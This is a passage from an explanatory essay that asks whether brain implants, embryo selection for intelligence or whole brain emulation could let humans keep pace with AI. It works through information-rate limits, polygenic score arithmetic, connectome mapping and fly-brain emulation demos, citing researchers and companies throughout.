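The same measure puts text from implants on a common scale, at five characters per word:

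| Way of producing text | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate's faster participant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink participants imagining finger movements | 40 | 3.3 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | 12 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | 13 |

Cursor scores are higher than typing scores partly because the computer picks the cursor's targets at random, so they are unpredictable. Meeting Neuralink's goal for speech would only bring its users level with people who can talk.

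Fingers and voice don't seem to cause the limit, because Zheng and Meister found similar rates in tasks where people only take in information. A shuffled pack of cards can be in any of about 2²²⁶ orders, so memorizing one means absorbing 226 bits. The 2018 record holder did it in 12.74 seconds, or 18 bits per second. In blindfold Rubik's cube contests, competitors study the puzzle and then solve it without looking. A record holder took in about 65 bits in 5.5 seconds of inspection, or 12 bits per second. Competitors typically spend about as long inspecting the cube as turning it, but if slow hands were the problem, turning it should take much longer.

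The figure for the senses comes mostly from the eye. Each of its 6 million cone cells can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion in total. Nobody has explained why so little of this gets through. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister points out that psychologists' theories of attention typically account for differences of about a factor of two, but this gap is a factor of 100 million.

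The slowness of human thought makes the prospects for merging with AI look poor. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* reports Meister's view that a brain link would let Musk communicate with a computer no faster than he could over a telephone. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, thinks that neural engineering might never get around this limit.

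The estimate is based on what people do, so it can't rule out a faster stream of thought that never reaches behaviour. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that implants could gain something by bypassing the body, and treats the size of any hidden stream as an open question. But the claim that a hidden stream runs a hundred thousand times faster than speech needs evidence, and the feeling of having a rich inner life isn't enough. People also feel that they see their whole surroundings in sharp detail, although their eyes resolve only a small area at a time.

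A person can think hard while producing very little output. A chess player may spend twenty minutes choosing among 30 legal moves. The choice carries about five bits, a rate of 0.004 bits per second. A faster connection to the board would not improve the move, and a chess engine's better move also carries only about five bits. Most of a superhuman mind's advantage comes from how it arrives at its answers, and that would still be true if people could send and receive a megabit per second.

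Musk half concedes this in the interview. He says that squeezing a complex idea into a few words may help by forcing people to work out what is essential. He expects people to become much more verbose as their data rate rises, and compares this with modern phone apps, which need several megabytes to display "Hello world". If that comparison is right, much of the extra bandwidth would carry padding.

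### Paradromics' sheep

Paradromics, a competing company, appears to have broken the limit already. It reports in *Think Fast* that its implant transferred more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and more than 100 bits per second with a delay of 11 milliseconds. It says these rates are 10 to 20 times those from BrainGate's or Neuralink's trials.

In the tests, researchers played sequences of tones to sheep, and a computer identified the tones using activity in the auditory cortex, which processes sound. To demonstrate this with text, the researchers assigned each letter a sequence of five tones and recovered the letters from the sheep's brain activity.

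This shows that the hardware can pick up a lot of information quickly, which matters because a slow or noisy implant would limit any user. It doesn't measure how fast anyone can form intentions, because the researchers chose the letters and the sheep only had to listen. A brain takes in a billion bits of sensory information per second, so reading 200 bits per second from it is consistent with the estimate that behaviour runs at 10 bits per second.

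Paradromics has also answered Zheng and Meister directly. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* calculates that the body needs far more than 10 bits per second just to control its posture. If 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions, and the brain sets them ten times a second, then:

14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

The calculation treats every posture as equally likely at every moment, regardless of the posture a tenth of a second earlier. That is like calculating a typist's information rate from the number of keys on the keyboard, ignoring how predictable English is. The calculation also counts the detail involved in carrying out movements. Jiang replies that a pianist or a cube solver makes only a few high-level choices per second, and that practised movements, reflexes and the body's mechanics turn each choice into detailed motion. An implant could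 send those details to a robot arm without the person thinking any faster.

The company's better argument is about experience. In a reply titled *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the company's chief executive, Angle, points out that hearing a description of the Grand Canyon is no substitute for seeing it, and that someone who tells a robot to play golf misses the fun of playing. Angle also explains why a slow mind may still need a detailed interface. A speed camera needs high resolution to read a number plate, even though the number takes very little data to send.

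Both points are good reasons to build better implants for people who are blind or paralysed, but they don't show that merging with AI would let humans keep pace with it. Angle agrees that more sensory input is unlikely to make people think faster, since the senses already supply far more than the mind uses.

### What a faster link could deliver

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about screens, which already show information faster than a brain can absorb it. A book of 100,000 words is about 5 million bits as plain text. A one-megabit-per-second link would deliver it in five seconds, but a typical reader would need about seven hours. Home internet connections are now faster than that link, but they haven't increased reading speed.

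An implant could help a little more with sending information to a computer than with receiving it. Suppose a programmer spends a tenth of the working day typing and clicking. By Amdahl's law, a perfect implant that eliminated this time would speed up the work by at most 1.11 times. A rival that doubles every 3.6 months would make the same gain in just over two weeks. A better interface would have helped far more in 1960, when Licklider's commander lost days to communicating with a computer.

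A person could still get more done with each bit if the machine did more of the work. Angle quotes Zheng and Meister's suggestion that a paralysed person could control a robotic exoskeleton with a few spoken words, such as "Siri: sip beer", while the robot predicts the rest. Ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 options, so in principle someone could choose among a thousand complete business plans in a second, though they would have to read the plans first to choose well.

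More prediction also makes it less clear whose output it is. BrainGate's language model corrects letters that the decoder got wrong, and a stronger model could finish the sentence or write the whole letter. Jiang argues that detecting something in a person's brain is not the same as that person saying it. An implant might pick up a word that the user considered and rejected, was reading silently, or was trying not to think about. The user has to select and confirm a word before it counts as their own, and adding electrodes can't eliminate the time that confirmation takes. Skipping confirmation would make the system faster, but it would also let the system output words as the user's without their agreement.

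### Writing into the brain

Merging with AI would also require writing signals into the brain, which is much less advanced than reading them. A decoder can learn from examples, because researchers know which movement they asked for and can record what the neurons did. To write an idea into a brain, they would need to know which neurons to activate, in what order, and how that pattern would fit with everything else the person knows. Electrodes are also imprecise, because their current activates nearby cells and fibres, including many unrelated to the intended signal.

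Writing information into the brain works best where the brain's layout is simple and well understood. Cochlear implants let many deaf people follow speech by stimulating the hearing nerve at around 20 points, because each part of that nerve handles a known range of pitch. Vision is harder, because stimulating a point in the visual cortex makes a person see only a spot of light, and a hundred spots make a very crude picture. Neuralink's planned vision implant, Blindsight, would begin at a resolution that Tesla North compares to early Atari graphics. Musk thinks later versions could outperform the human eye and let people see ultraviolet or radar.

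Even perfect artificial vision would be like another screen, with the same limits on how much people can absorb from it. An implant that taught people things would have to bypass perception. The memory devices that stimulate the hippocampus don't do this, since they only help patients store what they are already studying.

Physical skills would be especially hard to install. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of activity from a pianist's brain into another person's. The pattern would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, which all differ from the pianist's. Stimulation might still help someone learn faster by giving better feedback or making the brain more ready to change. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge would be easier to transfer.

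### Connecting brain areas, and brains

Some proposals avoid the 10-bit limit because they don't rely on sending more information through a person's behaviour. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the entire person, so far more information moves around inside a brain than comes out of it. Devices that added to this internal communication might improve thinking even if people spoke no faster.

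Benson-Tilsen sees more promise in this use of electrodes than in links to a computer. Long-distance fibres and their insulation take up about half of the human brain, a much larger share than in a mouse, and so much wiring is unlikely to have evolved unless communication between distant regions was valuable. Electronic links could carry signals between regions faster than nerve fibres do, and could join regions that have few direct connections.

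The number of connections is the main obstacle. According to Benson-Tilsen, today's devices have fewer than 10,000, and a major gain would probably need a million or more. The main bundle connecting the two halves of the brain has about 200 million fibres, nearly 200,000 times the number of electrodes in the N1.

Going from 1,024 electrodes to a million takes ten doublings. If the number doubled every two years, as transistors on a chip did for decades, that would take 20 years. But Neuralink described a chip for 1,024 electrodes in July 2021, and the N1 still had 1,024 in November 2026. Musk has promised a version with three times the capability. If that means three times the electrodes, it would amount to fewer than two of the ten doublings.

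A million electrodes would also need about 62,500 of the N1's threads. Each thread would have to reach its target without damaging blood vessels, then stay in place for years as the brain moves. The brain regions at either end of the link would have to learn to use unfamiliar signals, which adult brains do slowly. No human trial has tested whether such a link makes anyone more intelligent.

If it did work, the new ability would belong to the person more clearly than any other result of merging, because the thinking would still happen in the person's own neurons, with better connections between them. Relying on neurons would also limit the gain, since they would be no faster than before and the person could not download an improved version a few months later.

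The most radical proposal is to connect one person's brain to another's. Something similar occurs naturally in the Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan, who were born joined at the head, with a bridge of tissue between their brains. Their family and doctors have reported that each can sense some of what the other sees or feels. But their brains developed with the connection, so their case doesn't show that adults could learn to use one.

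Experiments with unconnected adults have been very modest. In BrainNet, a study published in 2019, two people watched a game like Tetris and used signals recorded through the scalp to tell a third, who could not see the whole screen, whether to turn a block. The third person received each answer as a magnetic pulse that produced either a flash of light or nothing. The groups got about 81% of the decisions right, but each message was a single bit, and saying "yes" or "no" would have been faster.

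Implants could carry much more, though only between people who both have them, as Musk points out. A linked group might share half-formed ideas that are hard to put into words, and might combine different kinds of expertise more closely than people can in a meeting. It would still compete with AI agents that can exchange exact copies of files and use them immediately, while each new member of a human group might need years to learn the others' signals. It would also be hard to say that any one person had kept pace, because the group's best ideas might have no single author and a member who left could lose much of the ability the link had provided.

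## Choosing and editing embryos for intelligence

Drugs, electrodes and gene edits in adults act on a brain that has finished growing. Choosing or changing an embryo's genes can't help anyone who is already alive, but it acts before the brain has begun to form, so it can affect every cell and the whole of development. Twin studies suggest that genes account for between half and four-fifths of the differences in IQ among adults in rich countries, so there is a lot of genetic variation for these methods to use.

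### Polygenic scores

At millions of places in the human genome, people commonly differ by a single letter of DNA. Almost none of these variants has a noticeable effect on intelligence by itself, but thousands of them have tiny effects. Researchers estimate the effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. A polygenic score adds up the estimates for one person:

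score = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₘ*x*ₘ

Each *x* is how many copies of a variant the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and each *b* is the estimated effect of one copy. Two copies of a variant worth 0.05 IQ points and one copy of a variant worth −0.02 add up to 0.08 points.

Researchers rate a score by the share of a trait's variance it explains. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is 15 points on IQ tests. The correlation between the score and the trait is the square root of the explained share, so a score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ correlates with it at about 0.35.

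Parents can use these scores during in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors collect eggs, fertilize them in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. A typical cycle yields about five viable embryos. These are full siblings that differ because each parent passes on a random half of their genes to each embryo. The clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, a laboratory reads the DNA, and the parents can choose the embryo with the highest score.

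### The expected gain

Compared with picking an embryo at random, the average gain is the product of three quantities:

expected gain = *i* × *r* × *s*

Here *i* is how far the best of *n* random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ. The spread among siblings, *s*, is 15/√2, or 10.6 points, because half of a population's genetic variance occurs between siblings.

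The best of ten draws lies 1.54 standard deviations above the average. With ten embryos and a score that explains 12% of the variance, the gain is therefore 1.54 × 0.346 × 10.6, or about 5.6 IQ points.

| Variance explained by the score | 2 embryos | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 points | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 12% | 2.1 points | 4.3 | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| 19% | 2.6 points | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
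| 50% | 4.2 points | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. Choosing from a hundred embryos gives a gain in intelligence only 63% larger than choosing from ten, and no clinic can collect a hundred eggs at once. Better genetic scores help more, but a score has to explain four times as much of the variance in intelligence to double the gain.

The table assumes that a score predicts differences between siblings as well as it does between strangers, but it usually predicts them less well. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that a score partly reflects people's ancestry and the homes their parents provide. Both help to predict which of two strangers will do better on a test, but siblings share them. If the correlation were a fifth lower within families, the worked example would give 4.5 points instead of 5.6.

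The chosen embryo may also fail to survive freezing, to implant or to reach birth. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen modelled these losses, and the limited supply of eggs, using records from two groups of IVF patients. Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* finds that using the best score of 2016 to choose among ten embryos should have added about 3 points, but that the realistic gain was 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

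### Early estimates

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, considered what selection could do if prediction were no longer the main obstacle. They assumed that the predictable differences in IQ among a couple's embryos had a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which is equivalent to using a genetic score that explains half of the variance in IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then add about 11.5 points. They still expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years, with larger effects possible over several generations.

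In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated how much couples could raise a child's IQ by selecting embryos with the polygenic scores then available. Their score explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ among 919 young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random to simulate 500 couples, and gave each couple ten simulated embryos. Picking the top-scoring embryo added about 3 IQ points on average, or 2.5 with five embryos.

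Individual results would vary widely around this average. Karavani and colleagues considered a more accurate score, which explained 15% of the variance, and assumed that it and the parents' IQs together captured all genetic influence. The best of ten embryos from average parents would then have an expected IQ of 106, but 95% of such children would score between 88 and 125, and about a quarter would score below 100.

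They also looked at 28 large families whose children had grown up, using height because genetic scores predict it much better than they predict IQ. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families. In five others, that child was shorter than the family's average.

### What companies sell in 2026

Scores have improved since then, and several American companies now offer them to parents. In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, a startup backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, announced a model that the company's founder said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company's white paper gives 14.3 points as the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. With ten embryos, the gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7 points. With five, it is about 5 points.

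In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev had already objected to comparing the top embryo with the bottom one, because parents who don't use a score pick an embryo more or less at random with respect to IQ.

The 7-point figure follows from the formula if the score explains 19% of the variance between siblings, as Nucleus reports. But the 19% includes a correction for measurement error. Nucleus checked its score against a short verbal and numerical test, and when people take that test twice, their results correlate at only about 0.6. This random error makes the score look less accurate than it is, so the usual correction is to divide the variance explained by 0.6. Without the correction, the score would explain about 11%, for a gain of 5.5 points. The correction is reasonable, but it only accounts for random error,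 and a few minutes of questions may not measure the same thing as a full IQ test.

Gusev calculated that selecting among ten embryos could add at most 6 IQ points, and about 3.5 with the genetic scores available when he wrote. He based the 6-point ceiling on a large 2022 study of siblings, which implied that the common variants used in scores could explain at most 14% of the variance in cognitive ability within families. He notes that one person's IQ results typically differ by 8 points between tests taken 30 days apart.

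His estimate and the company's are closer than they look. If the tests in the sibling study were as noisy as the one Nucleus used, the same correction would raise the 14% figure to 23%, which is above the company's 19%. The study is also disputed. Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Sasha Gusev* describes a later preprint that found an error in how the study had filled in missing genetic data. A gain of 5 to 7 points from ten embryos therefore seems plausible with the best current scores, before any losses during IVF, though most couples have fewer than ten.

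An average gain of that size doesn't mean parents can reliably tell which embryo would become their cleverest child. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.45, then even if the score explains 19% of the variance, the higher-scoring of two embryos would grow up to have the higher IQ only about 64% of the time. In September the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately determine which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus is appealing, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). The American Society for Reproductive Medicine went further in December 2025, concluding that the technology is unproven and clinics should not yet use it.

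### Stronger methods

Ordinary embryo selection is limited to the gene combinations that chance produces in a few embryos. Several proposed methods would create much better combinations than any couple could expect to find.

Iterated embryo selection would repeat the choice many times in a laboratory. Scientists would make embryos from several donors, pick those with the highest scores, and turn stem cells from them into new sperm and eggs to make the next embryos. Each round would be equivalent to a generation of selection, but scientists would not have to wait for children to grow up. According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, Carl Shulman first described this version of the idea in 2009.

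At 5.6 points a round, nine rounds would add about 50 points. But many variants in a score have no effect themselves and help prediction only because people tend to inherit them with variants that affect intelligence. Each round reshuffles the DNA and separates some of these pairs, so the score becomes less accurate. If its accuracy fell by a tenth each round, nine rounds would add about 35 points.

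Chromosome selection would choose among smaller units. People have 23 pairs of chromosomes, and each parent passes on one from each pair, usually after the two have swapped some segments. An embryo is therefore the result of 46 random choices, and the good and bad ones largely cancel out. A laboratory that could make each choice separately would avoid this. Suppose that the chromosomes are equally important and don't swap segments, and that the differences within pairs follow a bell curve. Taking the better chromosome every time would then give a gain of:

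√46 × 0.80 ≈ 5.4 standard deviations among siblings

With a score that explains 12% of the variance, that comes to about 20 IQ points. Only about one natural embryo in 30 million would score that high relative to its family. Branwen estimates that choosing chromosomes before fertilization could add about two standard deviations, or 30 points, but points out that nobody can read the DNA of a sperm or egg without destroying the cell.

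Editing would change the variants directly, so it would not depend on what the parents carry. But scientists would need to know which variants cause differences in intelligence, because changing one that merely accompanies the cause would do nothing. If a successful edit added 0.2 points and half of the edits hit the wrong variant, a 50-point gain would take 500 edits. Editing also damages some cells. Scientists working with stem cells could check their DNA and discard the damaged ones before making an embryo, but they cannot do this with the neurons of a living adult.

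### Benson-Tilsen's 50 points

Benson-Tilsen calculates what these methods could achieve with a score that already exists. It explains more than 12% of the variance in IQ, so each standard deviation of increase in the score should raise IQ by about a third of a standard deviation. Raising the score by ten standard deviations would therefore give:

10 × 1/3 × 15 = 50 IQ points

Benson-Tilsen thinks a laboratory could do this in a few months for very roughly $100,000 if scientists learned to trigger meiosis, the cell division that produces sperm and eggs, in cells that can keep growing in a dish. They could then select cells after each round of meiosis without making embryos in between.

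A 50-point gain would take the average child of average parents to an IQ of 150, a level that about one person in 2,300 reaches naturally. That gain is less than half of what Benson-Tilsen wants, which is to create many people seven standard deviations above average. Reaching his goal with the same score would require raising the score by 21 standard deviations instead of ten, unless the parents were already exceptional.

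### Getting the cell into the right state

A cell with the right DNA can still fail to become a healthy baby. Chemical marks on the DNA and the proteins around it control which genes are active, and sperm and eggs carry particular patterns of these marks. Some genes work properly only if one parent's copy is active and the other's is silent. Cells that have spent months in a dish may have lost these patterns.

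Benson-Tilsen says the main bottleneck is producing a cell in the right state, which scientists don't yet fully understand. Cloning shows how much a cell's state matters. Researchers put DNA from adult sheep cells into 277 eggs, and the only lamb born was Dolly, in 1996, even though that DNA had already produced a healthy animal. Researchers have since bred mice from eggs they grew from stem cells, but most of the embryos died, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in people.

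A laboratory might avoid the problem by taking chromosomes from natural sperm, eggs or newly fertilized eggs, which already carry the correct marks. This would work better for chromosome selection than for methods that need many rounds in a dish.

### Far outside the observed range

The 50-point calculation assumes that effects keep adding up as a genome's score rises. Nobody has tested this in people at ten standard deviations above average, because even people with an IQ of 150 don't have scores that high. The highest score among the world's eight billion people is probably little more than six standard deviations above average.

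Animal breeding gives some reason for optimism because it shows that selection can push a trait well beyond its original range. At eight weeks old, a broiler chicken of a 2005 breed weighed more than four times as much as one of a 1957 breed raised on the same feed. But Karavani and colleagues point out that selection for growth and production has also caused serious health problems in chickens and dairy cattle. Breeders could watch each generation grow up before breeding from it. Iterated selection in a laboratory would skip that step, so its mistakes could all appear together in the first children.

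Many variants affect several traits, so selecting for intelligence is likely to have unwanted effects. Gusev reports that the variants associated with higher IQ overlap somewhat with those that raise the risk of autism (a genetic correlation of 0.21) and, more weakly, anorexia (0.06). A side effect that hardly matters in ordinary embryo selection could be serious in the stronger methods. Suppose that a condition affects the 2% of people whose underlying risk exceeds some threshold, and that each round of selection raises IQ by 5.6 points and this risk by a tenth of a standard deviation. The share of people affected would rise to 2.5% after one round and 12% after nine.

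Laboratories could select against such risks too. Branwen argues that most variants that raise intelligence are associated with lower risks of disease, and recommends scoring embryos on many traits together. However, Karavani and colleagues show that selecting equally for several unrelated traits divides the gain in each by the square root of their number, so selecting for four traits would halve the gain in IQ.

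The score could also be wrong in ways that go unnoticed when gains are small. In one British dataset that Gusev discusses, variants' direct effects on people's own test results had a correlation of −0.59 with the effects associated with their parents' genes. Parents' genes can influence children through the home the parents provide, but it is hard to see why genes that help a child would be associated with a worse home. Gusev takes this as a sign that researchers don't yet understand what these scores measure. A method that raised a score by ten standard deviations would also greatly increase anything else the score picked up.

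### Twenty years to grow up

A child from an embryo chosen today would be born in 2027 and turn 20 in 2047. Few people do original research by that age, and most scientists don't finish their training until their late twenties. Even if AI time horizons doubled only every five years, instead of every few months as they do now, they would grow 16-fold before the child turned 20.

Repeating ordinary selection with each generation of births is slower still. If everyone involved had children at 25, three generations of choosing from ten embryos would add about 17 points, and the third generation would turn 20 in 2097. Iterated selection in a laboratory could replace the intermediate generations, but the resulting children would still have to grow up. Branwen expected the technique to take more than ten years to develop, possibly decades. If it were ready in 2036, the first people it produced would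 still be children in the mid-2050s, so it could affect the race with AI only if AI development slowed drastically or stopped.

Caution could double the delay. The children can't consent to the risks, and some problems might not appear until they are adults. If regulators allowed only a small first group and waited until those children turned 20 before permitting more, the next group would turn 20 more than 40 years after the first embryos were chosen or edited.

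Laws also limit how many people could use embryo selection. Much of Europe allows genetic testing of embryos only for serious medical conditions, and China forbids choosing them for traits such as intelligence, while the United States has no comparable restriction. Even there, parents need IVF, and the tests can cost up to $50,000, according to *Why 'great genes' matter for the American economy*. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* reports that the scores are based mostly on data from European volunteers and work poorly for people of other ancestries.

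Today's methods would make little difference if few people used them. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If everyone in a generation gained 7 points, about four times as many people would pass that mark. If only one baby in 50 gained those points, the number would rise by 6%.

The stronger methods could matter even on a small scale. If children of average parents gained 50 IQ points and varied as much as other people do, about a quarter would score above 160, compared with one person in 32,000 today. Ten thousand such children would include about 2,500 with scores that high, while all the children born worldwide in a year include roughly 4,000. This could greatly increase the number of exceptional scientists, if the gains proved real and safe.

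People born from selected or edited embryos would have abilities entirely their own, unlike a person who relies on an AI model. But embryo selection doesn't raise anyone's intelligence, because it determines which of several possible children is born. Editing changes a particular embryo, but only before that person has begun to think. So these methods would give today's adults cleverer successors, who would still think with neurons, rather than the new powers that the augmentation argument promises them.

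## Running a human mind on a computer

A person who grew from a selected embryo would still think at the speed of neurons, and nobody could upgrade their brain the way engineers upgrade software. Whole brain emulation would remove both limits by copying a particular brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy thinks and acts as the original would. The augmentation argument would then hold almost literally, because a mind made of software could have more speed and memory as soon as somebody paid for them, and could run in many places at once. Emulated people's thinking would also no longer be the slow part of the work, so Amdahl's law would no longer limit them.

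The standard technical plan is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). It distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces a system's internal workings, from a simulation, which may only reproduce its outward behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

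### Scanning, interpreting and simulating

Scanning comes first, and with current methods it destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Most of the workshop's participants thought an emulation would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across.

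Software then follows each neuron through the images, slice by slice, and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. This produces a wiring diagram, or connectome. An emulation also needs an estimate of how each neuron and synapse behaves, which the images show only indirectly.

In the last step, a computer simulates the brain by updating the state of every part many times a second. It also simulates a body and surroundings, so that the brain has something to sense and a way to act.

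Nobody would have to understand how a brain produces intelligence, only how each small part responds to its neighbours. But this works only if there is a level of detail below which smaller processes make no difference to thought. Someone can emulate an old computer by keeping track of its bits and ignoring the electrons in its circuits. Researchers don't know where the equivalent level lies in a brain, or whether there is one, and the cost depends enormously on the answer. For example, tracking 100 chemicals in each of 10¹⁶ tiny compartments means tracking 10¹⁸ quantities. If each update takes 1,000 operations and happens 10,000 times a second, the computer needs:

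10¹⁸ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ operations per second

Sandberg and Bostrom made similar estimates for other levels of detail and forecast when $1 million would buy enough processing power for each. They used a fast trend based on supercomputers and a slow one based on ordinary computers.

| What the computer tracks | Operations per second | Memory in terabytes | Fast trend | Slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
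| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Each neuron's firing and its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Voltages and currents inside neurons | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemical concentrations | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2044 | 2087 |
| States of proteins | 10²⁷ | 100 million | 2052 | 2100 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 300 trillion | 2111 | 2201 |

The workshop's consensus was that the right level of detail for simulating a brain was somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and chemical concentrations. Simulating chemical concentrations takes ten million times as much computing power as simulating only the firing. A modern AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the firing would take about 1,000 chips and the chemical concentrations about ten billion.

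The slow trend has held up better so far. It implied that a billion dollars would buy a computer capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second in about 2023. Frontier, the first supercomputer to officially reach that speed, did so in 2022 and cost around $600 million. On the same trend, a billion dollars would buy enough computing power to track voltages in about 2049 and chemical concentrations in about 2068. AI chips could bring those dates forward, since they trade precision for speed.

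### How much of a brain anyone has mapped

In 1986, researchers published a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Forty years later, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models of the worm reproduce some basic behaviours but can predict only seconds ahead. Much of the missing information is about how the neurons behave rather than how they connect.

The fruit fly came next, in 2024, when the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, but people still spent 33 person-years correcting it. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord with more than 166,000 neurons, the most in any map so far.

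Researchers have mapped only small samples of mammal brains. The largest from a mouse, published in 2025, is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is 0.2% of the mouse's brain, and people had fully checked only about 1,700 of the neurons. A human sample of similar size makes up 0.00007% of a brain. It contains about 16,000 cells, and people had checked only 104 of them when it was first released.

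A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 500,000 times as many as the male fly's map contains. Experts needed over three and a half hours to correct each neuron in the human sample. At that rate, a whole brain would take 150 million person-years. PATHFINDER, a tracing system from Google, reportedly makes correction 84 times as fast, which would cut the total to 1.8 million person-years. The real figure would be lower, because about 69 billion of the neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those are small and simple.

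The estimated cost of mapping a brain is falling quickly. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that a complete map of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and $7–21 billion for corrections alone. Its author now thinks new methods could produce one in about five years for $100 million. A human brain is nearly 3,000 times larger, so mapping it would cost almost $300 billion at the same price per cubic millimetre. The author expects a human emulation in "the next few decades".

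Finding out how neurons behave may be harder than mapping them. Microscopes can image dead tissue for as long as necessary, but researchers have to record activity in a living brain. In a mouse, they can record about a million neurons at once, roughly 1% of its brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think it may never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain. If so, researchers building an emulation would have to infer each neuron's behaviour from its structure. This looks at least partly possible, since the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably indicates its strength.

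Computers can already run models with as many neurons as a human brain, but these models are not copies of any person's brain. Lu and colleagues' Digital Twin Brain has 86 billion simplified neurons and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on 14,012 graphics processors. Its connections are based on statistics from volunteers' brain scans, which can't show individual synapses, and the model contains none of the volunteers' memories.

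### Virtual flies

The best evidence that wiring can reproduce behaviour comes from a 2024 model of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The strength of each connection comes from the wiring diagram:

effect of one neuron on another = sign × number of synapses × *W*

The sign is positive if the first neuron excites the second and negative if it inhibits the second. *W* is a single number for the entire brain. Shiu's group set it so that strong activity in the neurons that taste sugar produced about 80% of the maximum response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model then made 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, and 91% were correct.

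That is a remarkable result for a model with one adjustable number. But the model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and it leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons and most of the chemicals that change how neurons respond. It also can't learn, because its connections never change.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems attracted wide attention by connecting this model to a virtual body. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. The largest map of a mouse brain covers 0.2% of it.

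Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team explains that separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The brain model steers this software through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and the team chose many of the settings by hand. The simulated vision has little effect on what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing.

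Lifelike movement is weak evidence of a faithful copy. Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, describes connecting the wiring diagram of a worm, which has no legs, to the body of a virtual fly. The fly walked realistically, but only because a neural network had learned to walk by translating the worm's signals into leg movements. Almost any signals might have worked in place of the worm's. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, finds similar problems in the demonstrations that followed September's fly map. In one, a fly brain appeared to play a video game, but its creator had trained it on a single track and it could not play others.

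The body may matter more than these models account for. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of a fly's entire nervous system, published in June 2026. It reports that local circuits throughout the body coordinate much of the fly's behaviour.

The most serious omission from an emulated person would be the slow changes inside neurons. Synapses strengthen and weaken with experience, and over hours and days neurons adjust which proteins they make. A fly, whose wiring is largely innate, can groom itself without these changes. A human emulation with fixed connections might hold a conversation but could not remember it the next day or learn a new skill.

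### Fast, copyable people

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what society might look like if emulation succeeded before other kinds of AI did. He calls emulated people "ems" and expects a typical one to run about 1,000 times as fast as a human. At that speed, an em would experience a year in under nine hours. It would also exceed the limit of 10 bits per second on human behaviour, since the same thoughts and actions at 1,000 times the speed would be 10,000 bits per second on an outside clock.

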